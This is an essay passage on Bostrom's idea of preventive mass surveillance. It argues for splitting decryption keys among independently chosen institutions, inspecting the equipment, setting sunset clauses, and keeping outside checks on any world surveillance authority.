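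Bostrom suggests dividing control so that the system works only if several independent bodies agree. Cryptography makes this possible by splitting a key into shares. Suppose that five institutions each hold a share and any four can unlock the recordings. If each has a 10 per cent chance of falling under a would-be tyrant's control, and these chances are independent, the probability that at least four do so is about 0.05 per cent. But if one president appoints the heads of all five, the probability could be close to 10 per cent. The shares should therefore go to bodies that different people choose, such as a court, an opposition party and a foreign government.

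A split key also protects only the recordings that the operator has encrypted with it. An operator who owns the cameras can add a second, secret connection, so independent engineers would have to inspect the equipment regularly. Permission to use the system should expire unless the institutions renew it, because a government that has declared an emergency is usually slow to end it.

All these limits work only if someone can enforce them. When a national government ignores its courts, journalists can publish abroad, dissidents can flee and other countries can apply pressure. A world authority strong enough to impose surveillance on every country would face none of these outside checks. Separate national systems would preserve some of them, but would leave the gaps that Bostrom wants to close. Those gaps seem worth accepting while nobody has found a weapon as easy to make as the one he imagines.
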